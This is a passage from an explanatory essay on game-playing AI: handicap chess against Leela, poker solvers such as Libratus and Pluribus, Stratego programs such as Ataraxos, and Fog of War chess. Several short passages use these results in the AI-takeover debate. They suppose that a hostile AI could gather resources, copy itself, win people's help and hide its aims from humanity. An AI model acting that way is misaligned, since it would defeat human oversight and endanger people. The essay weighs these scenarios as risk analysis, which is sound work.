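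So Leela improved at this contest by becoming more specialised, not more general. The general intelligence came from its developers, who recognised that removing a knight had changed the game and arranged suitable practice. Kaufman also updates the opening moves and chooses which network each version uses. A human grandmaster playing without a knight can make much of that adjustment alone.

### Skill and material as an exchange rate

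A handicap shows how much material offsets a given advantage in skill. The table gives estimates of how strong a person must be to score half the points against Leela or KataGo at each handicap. The queen-for-a-knight figure comes from Leela Chess Zero's account of the $300 challenge, and the other chess figures come from its report on Jerusalem. The chess figures use the international chess federation's scale, on which International Masters are rated roughly 2,400 and grandmasters 2,500 or more.

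| Person's head start | Person's time | Strength needed to break even | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 2,900 | 59 games against top-50 players |
| Chess: queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | 2,600 | Over 400 games |
| Chess: queen | Blitz | About 2,400 | Developers' estimate |
| Chess: knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2,600 | Estimate; two games in Jerusalem |
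| Chess: rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2,400 | Estimate after 31 games |
| Chess: two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2,000 | Estimate after five games |
| Go: two stones | 5 hours, then 30 seconds per move | Near the world's best | Shin's three games |

The project also estimates what each missing piece is worth at the start of the game. If one particular pawn counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a rook 4 and a queen 8. In slow chess, moving from knight to rook odds adds 1 unit of material and lowers the required rating by 200 points. In blitz, moving from rook to queen odds adds 4 units and lowers it by about 500 points, or 125 per unit. These estimates are too rough to show exactly how the rating drop per unit changes, but we have no reason to expect it to stay constant.

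Thinking time has a large effect. At rook odds, Leela's results imply a strength of 2,909 in blitz and 2,321 in slow games, a gap of almost 600 points. The developers note that people play about 500 points worse in blitz even without a handicap, so they suggest that a handicap widens the gap. But the slow games included many weaker players, who are happy to take the early draws that Leela tends to accept. Against titled players alone, Leela's strength in slow games was 2,417, which reduces the gap to about 500, so the handicap may not widen it.

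The head start a weaker player needs also depends on how complicated the stronger side can keep the position. A player who is a rook ahead wants to trade pieces, because each trade removes opportunities for mistakes and makes the extra rook count for more. Leela plays to keep the position complicated, or to close it so that an extra queen has nowhere useful to go. Beating it at queen-for-knight odds took more than 70 moves on average. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 90–92%. Shin used the flying knife for the same purpose as trading pieces, to use up a large part of the board before KataGo could make it complicated.

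### A cleverer but poorer AI

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity sometimes point to handicap chess, arguing that such an AI might start with very few resources and that intelligence alone may not make up the difference. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes beating Stockfish, a leading standard engine, at queen odds. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Trading off all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, an advantage of 50% in a much simpler game. Stockfish won some pieces but never had enough of its own to recover. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly concludes from chess that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

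People on the other side of the debate can point to the results of training an engine for handicap play. In blitz, a person now needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even against Leela at queen odds, so a head start that looked safe against a standard engine was far from safe against a specialised one. The change was also fast. Liang lost nine months after Navara won at knight odds, and the Leela Chess Zero project expects handicap play to keep improving much faster than ordinary chess.

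Both arguments are right about chess. Titotal's game refutes the claim that a large enough advantage in skill always wins, but Leela's results show that we can't judge a safe margin by testing a system that never trained for the situation. Practice matters for people too. Shin, Smerdon and Xiong all did badly at first and then won, although Nakamura's results went the other way. People's first games would be the relevant ones if humanity had only one attempt.

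However, neither side can use the chess figures to work out how an AI would fare against humanity, because there is no way to convert a rook into money, soldiers or computing power. Even within chess, the number of rating points a piece was worth changed by hundreds when the time limit or the engine's training changed.

The resources in a real conflict also wouldn't stay fixed. Leela can't add pieces to the board, copy itself to play on other boards, or win over its opponent's pieces. An AI outside a bounded contest might be able to acquire resources, copy itself, and persuade people to help it, which would make its initial lack of resources less important. But people could also do things that chess forbids, such as cutting off the AI's power or bringing in more defenders. And an AI that needed to run slow physical experiments, or depended on people to act for it, might benefit much less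 from its intelligence than Leela does in chess.

Simplifying would also be harder against a hostile AI. Shin knew that he was in a contest and that he was ahead, and he could count the points to check. In both Go and chess, players can also see every piece the opponent has. People facing a hostile AI might not know that a contest was under way or whether they were ahead, especially if the AI concealed its aims until it had gathered more resources.

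## Poker: bluffing by calculation

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards, so they can bluff, which means betting with a bad hand in the hope that an opponent with a better one will fold. A program can work out how often to bluff from the rules alone, even though bluffing looks like a social skill that depends on reading and misleading people. In a small enough version of poker, the calculation takes only a little algebra.

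### Poker with three cards

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised such a game in 1950. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Ann can check, which means passing, or bet one more chip. If she checks, Ben has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

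A king should always call a bet, and a jack should always fold to one. Ben should never bet with a queen after Ann checks, because a jack would fold and a king would call. Suppose Ann always checks at the start, which doesn't worsen her average result. The remaining decisions are how often Ben should bluff with the jack and how often Ann should call with the queen.

Ben always bets with the king. Let b be the probability that he also bets with the jack. When Ann has the queen, Ben is equally likely to have either of the other cards. If he bets and she folds, she loses 1 chip. If she calls, she wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so her average result is

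(2b − 2) / (b + 1)

This equals −1, the result of folding, when b = 1/3. If Ben bluffs less often than that, Ann should always fold the queen, and if he bluffs more often, she should always call. At exactly one third, she can't gain by choosing one over the other.

Now let c be the probability that Ann calls with the queen. When Ben has the jack, checking always loses 1 chip. If he bluffs, half the time Ann has the king and he loses 2. Otherwise she has the queen, and he loses 2 if she calls and wins 1 if she folds. His average result is

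½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3c)

which equals −1 when c = 1/3. So Ann should call with the queen a third of the time. The value of the game follows from the six equally likely deals.

| Ann's card | Ben's card | What happens | Ann's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Ben bets, Ann folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Ben bluffs 1/3 of the time; Ann calls 1/3 of his bluffs | +2/3 |
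| Queen | King | Ben bets; Ann calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Ben bluffs 1/3 of the time; Ann always calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both check | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so Ann loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. She is at a disadvantage because she acts first. Ann has other equilibrium strategies, in which she bets with some of her kings and bluffs with jacks a third as often as she bets with kings, but none does better.

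If Ben never bluffed, Ann could fold every queen when he bet and at least break even. If he bluffed with every jack, she could call with every queen and win 1/6 of a chip per hand. If he bluffs at the right rate, he profits without knowing anything about Ann, even if he tells her his strategy in advance. His strategy picks actions at random with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

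### How a program arrives at bluffing

Real poker has far too many situations to solve by hand. The usual method is counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, in which a program starts by playing at random and keeps track of which actions it would have done better to take. After each round of self-play, it calculates the value v(a) of every action it could have taken and the average value v of the strategy it actually used. The running total of the differences is the action's regret:

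R(a) = sum over all rounds of [v(a) − v]

In the next round, the program picks each action with a probability proportional to its regret, treating negative regrets as zero. This rule is called regret matching. If no regret is positive, the program picks each action with equal probability.

Suppose Ann and Ben both learn this way, with Ann still checking first. The table tracks Ben's decision when he holds the jack. In round 1, both make all their other decisions by tossing a coin.

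| Round | Ben's chance of bluffing | Value of bluffing | Value of checking | Total regret for bluffing | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 3 | 25% | −2 | −1 | −0.50 | +1.00 |

Bluffing does well in round 1 because Ann folds half the time, even with a king. By round 2 she has learned to call with both her queen and her king, so Ben's bluffs lose 2 chips each. In round 4 he stops bluffing. Ann now loses whenever she calls with the queen, because Ben bets only with a king. After a few more rounds she starts to fold the queen, which eventually makes bluffing profitable again. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over all rounds approach one third. The program's final answer is this average, not the strategy from the last round.

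In a full game, CFR keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can tell apart, such as holding a jack after the opponent has checked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that CFR weights the values in each situation by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead there. It ignores how likely the player's own choices are to lead there, so the program also learns about situations its current strategy avoids. KataGo's self-play lacks this feature, which may be part of why KataGo never learned about rings. A later version, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero, so Ben would return to bluffing sooner.

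In a two-player zero-sum game, CFR drives both players' average regret towards zero. When average regret is near zero, neither player could have done much better by using a single fixed strategy against the other's average play, so their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

### Libratus

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. "No-limit" means players can bet everything they have. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, puts the two-player version at about 10^161 decision points, too many for CFR to visit even once. Their program, Libratus, therefore began with a simplified game that included only certain bet sizes and grouped similar hands together, reducing 55 million possible hands in the third round to 2.5 million groups. A version of CFR that samples possible actions then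 produced a "blueprint" strategy for this game.

From the third round on, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand while it was playing. This is harder than looking ahead in chess, because one part of a poker game can't be solved in isolation. Ben's bluffs with the jack, for instance, work only because he also bets with the king. Libratus therefore looked for a new strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards the opponent held. Against the previous best program, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of a hand) per hand, while the full system won by 63 ± 28.

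In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. The professionals shared $200,000 in prize money, most of which depended on their results. Libratus beat each of them individually and won by 147 units per hand overall. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at about 50. If the hands were independent, the probability of a result this good by luck would be about 0.02%. That figure is only a rough guide because both sides changed their play during the match, but the margin leaves little doubt that Libratus was better.

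The professionals looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. In the early rounds, it treated an unfamiliar bet as if it were the nearest size in the blueprint, which left small errors to exploit. Each night, Libratus computed proper responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, typically three per day. The professionals were therefore helping to find weaknesses that Libratus then removed, whereas KataGo did not change while people were attacking it.

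Each evening, Libratus's opponents received a log of every hand it had held, Noam Brown recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. Players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. Brown also says that Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, and an opponent holding the second-best possible hand would think for five minutes. Professionals had associated such "overbets" with bad players, but many began using them after the match.

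### Pluribus

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for the more common six-player game. Like Libratus, it computed a blueprint through self-play and then searched for better strategies during play. Solving to the end of the hand would have taken too long with six players, so Pluribus looked only part of the way ahead. From there, its search let each player follow either the blueprint or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This prevented a mistake that ordinary search makes when information is hidden. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy if you assume that your opponent will always play all three equally often, but it looks bad once the search allows the opponent to switch to paper.

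Before each action, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then acted on the hand it had. This kept its bets from revealing its cards.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In the first, Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 units per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, the professionals Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias separately played five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 units per hand, with a standard error of 15. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Brown called the 48-unit margin roughly what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players.

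These margins would have been impossible to distinguish from luck without a method called AIVAT, which removes some of the luck from each result. Suppose Pluribus decides to bet 40% of the time and check 60% of the time, and estimates that betting is worth 30 chips and checking 10. The average is 18. If the random choice is a bet, Pluribus was lucky by about 12 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 12 from its result for the hand. If the choice is a check, AIVAT adds 8. Over many hands these corrections cancel out, so even a bad estimate can't bias the result. AIVAT makes similar corrections for the cards. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, say it cut the variance by a factor of about nine, which makes 10,000 hands as informative as about 90,000 without it.

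Even so, the evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. With a standard error of 25, its true margin in the first experiment could plausibly be anything from about zero to nearly 100. Its results stayed fairly steady, and Brown and Sandholm take this as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. But 10,000 hands split among 13 people gave each of them little time to look for one, whereas the attack on KataGo took about a million games to find.

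Pluribus also needed little computation. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the computation for Libratus at over 15 million core-hours, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. The blueprint for Pluribus took 12,400 core-hours, or about $144 at 2019 prices, and Pluribus played on two ordinary processors.

### What the programs did without

Neither program used language or had any knowledge of people, and neither learned from records of human games. Pluribus played the same strategy against everyone. Libratus used its opponents' bets to decide which gaps in its strategy to repair, but nearly all the repairs were equilibrium strategies that would work against anyone. Both programs calculated how an opponent might respond by assuming the opponent was trying to win, without considering whether a particular player might be tired or angry.

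The programs got a lot of help from their designers and the rules. Brown and Sandholm based most of Libratus's bet sizes on those used by earlier poker programs. The rules supplied a perfect simulator and an exact score, and every hand in the matches began with the same number of chips.

People have trouble carrying out mixed strategies even when they know the right probabilities. Elias thought the ability to carry them out was Pluribus's major strength. In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he said that people try to do the same but most can't be perfectly random and consistent. An opponent may notice that a person bluffs too often after a bad loss, but if a program picks its bluffs with a random number generator, the opponent can learn only how likely it is to bluff.

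### What the mathematics guarantees

In Kuhn's game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average as Ann and wins at least that much as Ben, so a player who alternates between the two roles will at least break even on average. This holds even if the opponent knows the full strategy, which may be why the nightly logs didn't help the professionals win.

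However, Libratus only approximated an equilibrium, and Brown and Sandholm could measure their methods' error only in much smaller versions of poker. In one of these, a program that rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest known size could lose 1,465 units per hand to the opponent best able to exploit it. Calculating a new response to each bet reduced that loss to 119. A program can therefore beat every person it plays and still have large weaknesses, as KataGo did.

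With three or more players, even a player who follows an equilibrium strategy perfectly can lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate one reason with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose places on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing everyone evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If each player picks a different one, they may end up next to each other even though each followed an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

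Another reason is that other players' choices can cost you money even when you make no mistake. In some equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, one player can shift winnings between the other two without reducing their own. Players could do this deliberately. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) points out that although poker bans open collusion, players can still signal to each other within the rules.

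Pluribus had no guarantee of success, but its record shows that the method can work anyway. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reached a similar conclusion from experiments with three-player Kuhn poker. Pluribus may have succeeded partly because most players in a six-player hand fold early, often leaving only two. But the professionals also had instructions not to collude, and they didn't know one another's identities. The experiment therefore didn't test Pluribus against five people working together to beat it, as we would expect humans to do in a conflict with a dangerous AI.

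### The cost of ignoring the opponent

Kuhn's game also shows how much equilibrium play can give up by not exploiting a weak opponent. Suppose Ann always calls with the queen. Ben's equilibrium strategy wins only 1/18 of a chip per hand, because he bluffs at exactly the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for her. If he stopped bluffing, he would win 1/6, three times as much. A good human player would notice her habit and stop bluffing.

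Provost and colleagues call an error like Ann's, where she takes a reasonable action too often, a frequency mistake. An equilibrium strategy gains nothing from such errors, but it profits from expected-value mistakes, which are actions that lose money even against perfect play, such as folding a king. Rock-paper-scissors has no expected-value mistakes, but real poker is so complicated that even the best professionals make them often, and Libratus could win by a wide margin from those mistakes alone.

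Exploiting an opponent is also risky. If Ben stops bluffing and Ann notices, she can fold her queens and wipe out his profit. Brown and Sandholm add that in large games, existing methods needed to see more hands than a person does to learn an opponent's habits. A program that ignores its opponents may therefore win less from a table of beginners than a perceptive human would, but it doesn't need to understand the best humans to beat them.

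### Poker programs now

Since Libratus and Pluribus, equilibrium programs have become standard study tools for players. GTO Wizard, a company that sells such tools, has a program that learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play and calculates its strategy during the game. Provost and colleagues, who work there, report that in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 194 units per hand over 150,000 hands. Like KataGo's rating, this result comes from play between programs, so it doesn't show how much the program would win by against people. General-purpose language models were still losing to GTO Wizard's program in spring 2026, even when guided by Li and colleagues' expert-written rules.

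The calculations have also become much faster. *GPU-CFR* (2026) describes an 80-fold speed-up of CFR on graphics processors. Pitt reports in *More Powerful Than Ever* (2026) that GTO Wizard's customers can solve the opening round of a tournament hand with up to nine players in seconds, even from a phone.

The company's main playing program still doesn't adjust to individual opponents, but its tools help a person do so. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes how this works in Omaha, a related form of poker. The user draws on their own understanding of an opponent to specify the mistakes that opponent makes, and the software calculates how to exploit them.

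All these programs benefit from the fact that poker has little hidden information. A hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so a program can consider every pair before it bets. The board game Stratego has far too many possible hidden arrangements for a program to consider them all.

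## Stratego: planning against hidden pieces

Stratego is a two-player war game on a 10-by-10 board with two lakes that no piece can enter. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them: a Flag, six Bombs and 33 soldiers of various ranks. The players then take turns moving one piece. Each can see where the other's pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the weaker one comes off the board. The Marshal is the strongest soldier, but it loses if the Spy, the weakest, attacks it. Bombs can't move, and they defeat every attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

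A weak piece can be useful while the opponent thinks it might be strong. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a program chased an enemy Colonel with a mere Scout. The human opponent decided that the pursuer was probably the Marshal, tried to ambush it with the Spy, and lost the Spy.

### Why the poker methods fail

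Each Stratego player can arrange their 40 pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways, counting identical pieces as interchangeable. Poker programs evaluate all 1,326 possible hold'em hands together, because the value of a bluff depends on what the player would have done with other cards. The same approach is impractical in Stratego, where a program checking a billion arrangements per second would need about three million times the age of the universe to get through them all. Games also last hundreds of moves, which makes it hard to tell which moves decided the result.

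DeepMind's program DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching ahead or explicitly estimating what the hidden pieces were. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains how it learned by self-play to choose a move directly from what a player can see. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked third there, and DeepMind announced that AI had mastered Stratego.

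That was premature. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out that most players had left Gravon by then, and that its final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training it would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

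### Three networks

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. It consists of three neural networks and a search procedure.

The setup network arranges the pieces before the game. It fills one square at a time, picking each piece at random with probabilities that depend on the pieces it has already placed. The arrangements vary, so an opponent can't prepare for a particular one. The Flag ends up behind a wall of Bombs about two-thirds of the time.

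The move network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, much like AlphaZero's policy and value. Besides the current position, its input includes a record of which pieces have moved, which have chased or fled from a known enemy piece, and which have moved to protect another. An experienced player would use these clues too. For example, a piece that runs away from a Captain is probably weaker than a Captain. The researchers chose which clues to include, though the network had to learn what they meant.

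The belief network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from games that the finished setup and move networks played against themselves. The data from these games includes both sides' pieces, so every position comes with the right answer. The network guesses the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, so it can learn not to give the opponent two Marshals. Each run produces one complete arrangement, and likely arrangements come up more often than unlikely ones.

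The belief network was trained only on self-play, so it treats a person's moves as if Ataraxos had made them. To make it work better against people, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard way to keep a network from relying too heavily on details of its training data.

### Learning without going in circles

In the three-card poker game, Ben's bluffing and Ann's calling kept changing in response to each other, and only their averages settled. The same can happen in Stratego on a much larger scale. Keeping an average of every past strategy is awkward with large neural networks, so Ataraxos damps the swings instead.

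The program prevents swings in strategy with regularization, here a penalty for straying too far from random play. For the move network, random play means picking a movable piece at random and then one of its moves at random. The setup network gets a bonus for variety, which has a similar effect. Early in training, the penalty is strong enough to keep any strategy from becoming extreme, so the program can safely make large updates and improve quickly. The penalty gradually weakens because it would eventually prevent good play. The updates shrink too, because large ones would bring back the swings.

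In training round t, the weight of the move network's penalty is

0.05 / t^0.3

The penalty falls from 0.05 in round 1 to 0.006 in round 1,000, and to about 0.002 by the end of training, after some 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, stays at its maximum for about the first 2,300 rounds and drops to a twentieth of that by about round 35,000. The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too slowly. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its play became predictable, often easy to exploit, and slow to improve.

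Ataraxos's main training run covered 163 million games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash, and took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Training the belief network took another four days on four H100s. The two stages together cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Ataraxos was still an inefficient learner in Chollet's sense, since a person playing ten games a day would need about 45,000 years to play 163 million.

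### Searching with fifty guesses

Before each move, Ataraxos draws a sample of possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network and tries every legal move against each one. It plays out 1,000 continuations in total, so if it has 20 legal moves, it uses about 50 arrangements. In each continuation, the move network plays both sides for 40 moves, and each side sees only what it would see in a real game. The network then rates the final position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The average rating for a candidate move is its value, q. This takes about 1.3 seconds.

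Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest q, since that would make it predictable. It gives each move a new probability proportional to

[e^q × r^0.002 × p^0.02]^(1/0.022)

Here p is the move network's original probability for the move, and r is the move's probability under random play. Suppose there are three legal moves with the same r, which cancels out. The weights below are relative to move A.

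| Move | p | q | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 43% |
| B | 30% | 0.12 | 1.32 | 56% |
| C | 10% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1% |

B's value is only 0.02 higher than A's, or one percentage point in expected score if a draw counts as half a win, but that is enough to make B the most likely choice. The calculation is essentially one more step of training, applied to a single position. It takes far less computation than working out a strategy for the rest of the game, as Libratus did.

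Search added about 120 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 67% against the move network alone, although Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego. When they replaced the belief network with guesses that assumed random play, the program lost 70 of those points. They also tried removing p from the formula, which let the search ignore the move network's original preferences. The rating fell by almost 500 points, far below the program without search, because the search had started choosing moves that worked only against the move network's own habits. KataGo's blind spot for rings probably had a similar cause.

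### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones, and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player in the world. He played 20 online games against Ataraxos over three weeks, for $1,000 plus $100 per win and $50 per draw. The researchers spread the games out so he could rest and prepare new tactics. They also told him Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could keep using any weakness he found.

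Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, so Niemeijer earned $1,300. Its 85% score corresponds to an advantage of about 300 Elo points. Strong Stratego players have to take risks and act unpredictably, so even the best lose fairly often. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, told Sokota and colleagues that margins at the top are normally very small. Ataraxos then played 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship in August and won 38.

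Players found the program's pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. The program used some common bluffs less but used others that people consider far too risky. When it was losing, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players thought rude. It also seemed "preternaturally lucky", as if it always had the right piece in the right place. A player who has prepared for many possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces will tend to look lucky whichever one is real.

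Twenty games were enough to show that Ataraxos was the stronger player, but far too few to rule out a weakness like KataGo's. Niemeijer had no copy of Ataraxos to practise against, and Sokota and colleagues do not report training an attacker against it. They have published their code, so other researchers could train one.

### The same recipe in other games

Sokota and colleagues used the same approach for three more games.

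| Game | What is hidden | Result | Training of the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | The opponent's 40 pieces | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss against Niemeijer | 16 H100s for 7 days |
| Barrage Stratego | The opponent's 8 pieces | Won four 50-game series against three top players | 4 H100s for 12 days |
| Hanabi | The player's own cards | Best scores of any program | 1 smaller chip for 2 days per version |
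| Dou dizhu | The other two players' cards | Beat two leading earlier programs | 4 H100s for 2 days |

Barrage is a faster and riskier form of Stratego. The belief network was still in training when the matches began, so the program played the first three series without search. Niemeijer, who was also the top-ranked Barrage player, came closest to beating it, with 21 wins, 26 losses and three draws. He then played a second series against the full program and did worse, with 14 wins, 31 losses and five draws, even though by then he knew its style and the kinds of setup it used.

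Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help one another with a limited number of clues. When all players used search, teams of Ataraxos programs reached the maximum score of 25 in 58% to 90% of games, depending on the number of players. But every partner was another copy of the program, and it might do much worse with human partners, who follow their own conventions about what a clue means. The tests in dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two, were also only against other programs.

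The method is therefore general, but each program it produces is narrow. Even Barrage, a close relative of Stratego, needed new networks and a separate training run, whereas the same person was the leading human opponent in both games. The researchers also adapted the method considerably. They used a different type of network for Hanabi, broke each play in dou dizhu into a series of smaller choices, and chose new training settings for every game.

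Another recent study, by a team that included several of the people behind Ataraxos, found that a general-purpose family of algorithms called policy gradient methods sometimes does better than algorithms built on game theory at games with hidden information. According to MIT News, researchers had long assumed that the game-theory algorithms would clearly win. If general methods work this well, the narrowness of each program is only slightly reassuring, because a team that can already produce one specialist program for a few thousand dollars can produce another when it needs one, as long as someone recognises the new contest and can describe it to a computer.

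### Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess. In this game, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the king.

Obscuro evaluates positions with the ordinary chess engine Stockfish and chooses its moves by search, with no self-play training. During the game it keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million. On each turn it picks a few hundred at random and builds a tree of continuations from them. A version of CFR, the method behind the poker programs, calculates a strategy for the tree while the search extends the most relevant branches.

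The hard part is deciding which positions to leave out. A player's best move depends on what the opponent believes, which depends on what the opponent thinks the player believes, and so on. Following this chain to the end involves at most 1.6 million combinations of hands in two-player hold'em, but can involve 10^18 positions in Fog of War chess. Obscuro shortens the chain by dropping a position if the player knows that the opponent knows that the player has ruled it out. This can discard something important, so the method has no general guarantee, but it works well in practice.

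Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the world's top-ranked player and lost four. The games took place over two days, so the player could analyse the first ten overnight. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, and Obscuro ran on consumer hardware.

The program relies heavily on earlier work on ordinary chess. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 82% against the weakened one. But the weakened version still scored 55% against the previous best program, so the new search was valuable in itself. The approach would be hard to apply to Stratego, which has no equivalent of Stockfish and has too many possible arrangements for any computer to store a list of them.

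### When a simulator is possible

Sokota and colleagues conclude that their approach makes practical AI possible for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, a report on the paper's publication in *Nature*, Zewe (2026) mentions military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity as possible uses. Simulators would be much easier to build for some of these than for others.

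Many real conflicts can't be practised fast enough for an AI to learn them the way Ataraxos learned Stratego. Ataraxos learned from 208 billion moves, and its simulator can process millions per second. At one second per move, a single simulator would have needed about 6,600 years. An AI can't practise at Ataraxos's speed if each attempt requires a real aircraft or a real person's reaction, unless a computer can imitate these well enough.

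Some inaccuracy in a simulator is acceptable. Competitive online Stratego declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but Ataraxos learned better when its simulator did so after 100. Leaving out a whole type of event is more serious. The belief network can predict only the 12 types of piece in Stratego, so it could never identify a thirteenth. In a war, the enemy may well have a weapon that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

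A perfect simulator isn't always enough either. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports that learning from patterns alone was not enough in Nim, a children's matchstick game with a known optimal strategy.

Some real conflicts come close to meeting the condition. Suppose a country hides ten missiles among a hundred shelters, and an enemy must choose which shelters to attack. There are about 17 trillion ways to place the missiles, but a computer could simulate an attack almost instantly, and both sides could learn by self-play. A sealed-bid auction is another good candidate because its rules determine exactly who wins and what they pay, although the designer would have to guess how much the item might be worth to other bidders. Generals.io, an online war game with hidden territory, is simple enough to simulate in full.

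In computer security, a defender can copy a network and let programs attack the copy, which runs the same software as the original. But real software runs far more slowly than a game of Stratego, and the copy leaves out employees who might reveal a password to a stranger.

Most business negotiations don't meet the condition, because either side can propose new terms, find another partner or walk away. A program that learned by bargaining with copies of itself might also rely on signals that only the copies understand, as could happen in Hanabi. War as a whole is even further from meeting the condition, since no simulator covers everything that armies, governments and civilians might do.

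Even in the missile example, the enemy can act outside the simulator, for example by bribing a driver to reveal which shelters are full. A program that found the best possible way to randomise the missiles would be no help against an enemy who knew where they were.

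## Real-time contests: StarCraft, Generals.io, dogfights and drone races

In Go, poker and Stratego, players take turns, so quick reactions matter little. In a real-time contest, both sides act at once, and a machine that aims better or gives more orders per second can win with an ordinary plan. Such a win still counts, but it is poor evidence that the machine would do well in contests that depend less on speed.

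### StarCraft and Dota 2

In the computer war game StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and directs dozens of units, while seeing only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from records of human games and then by playing against a league of other programs, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the rest. In December 2018 it beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. It gave fewer orders per minute than he did on average, but in battles it controlled its units with a precision that no person could match. It could also see every area visible to its forces simultaneously, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map. In January 2019, when DeepMind revealed the result, MaNa won a live game against a version that had to use a camera. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small raiding force, and AlphaStar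 kept bringing its army back to defend.

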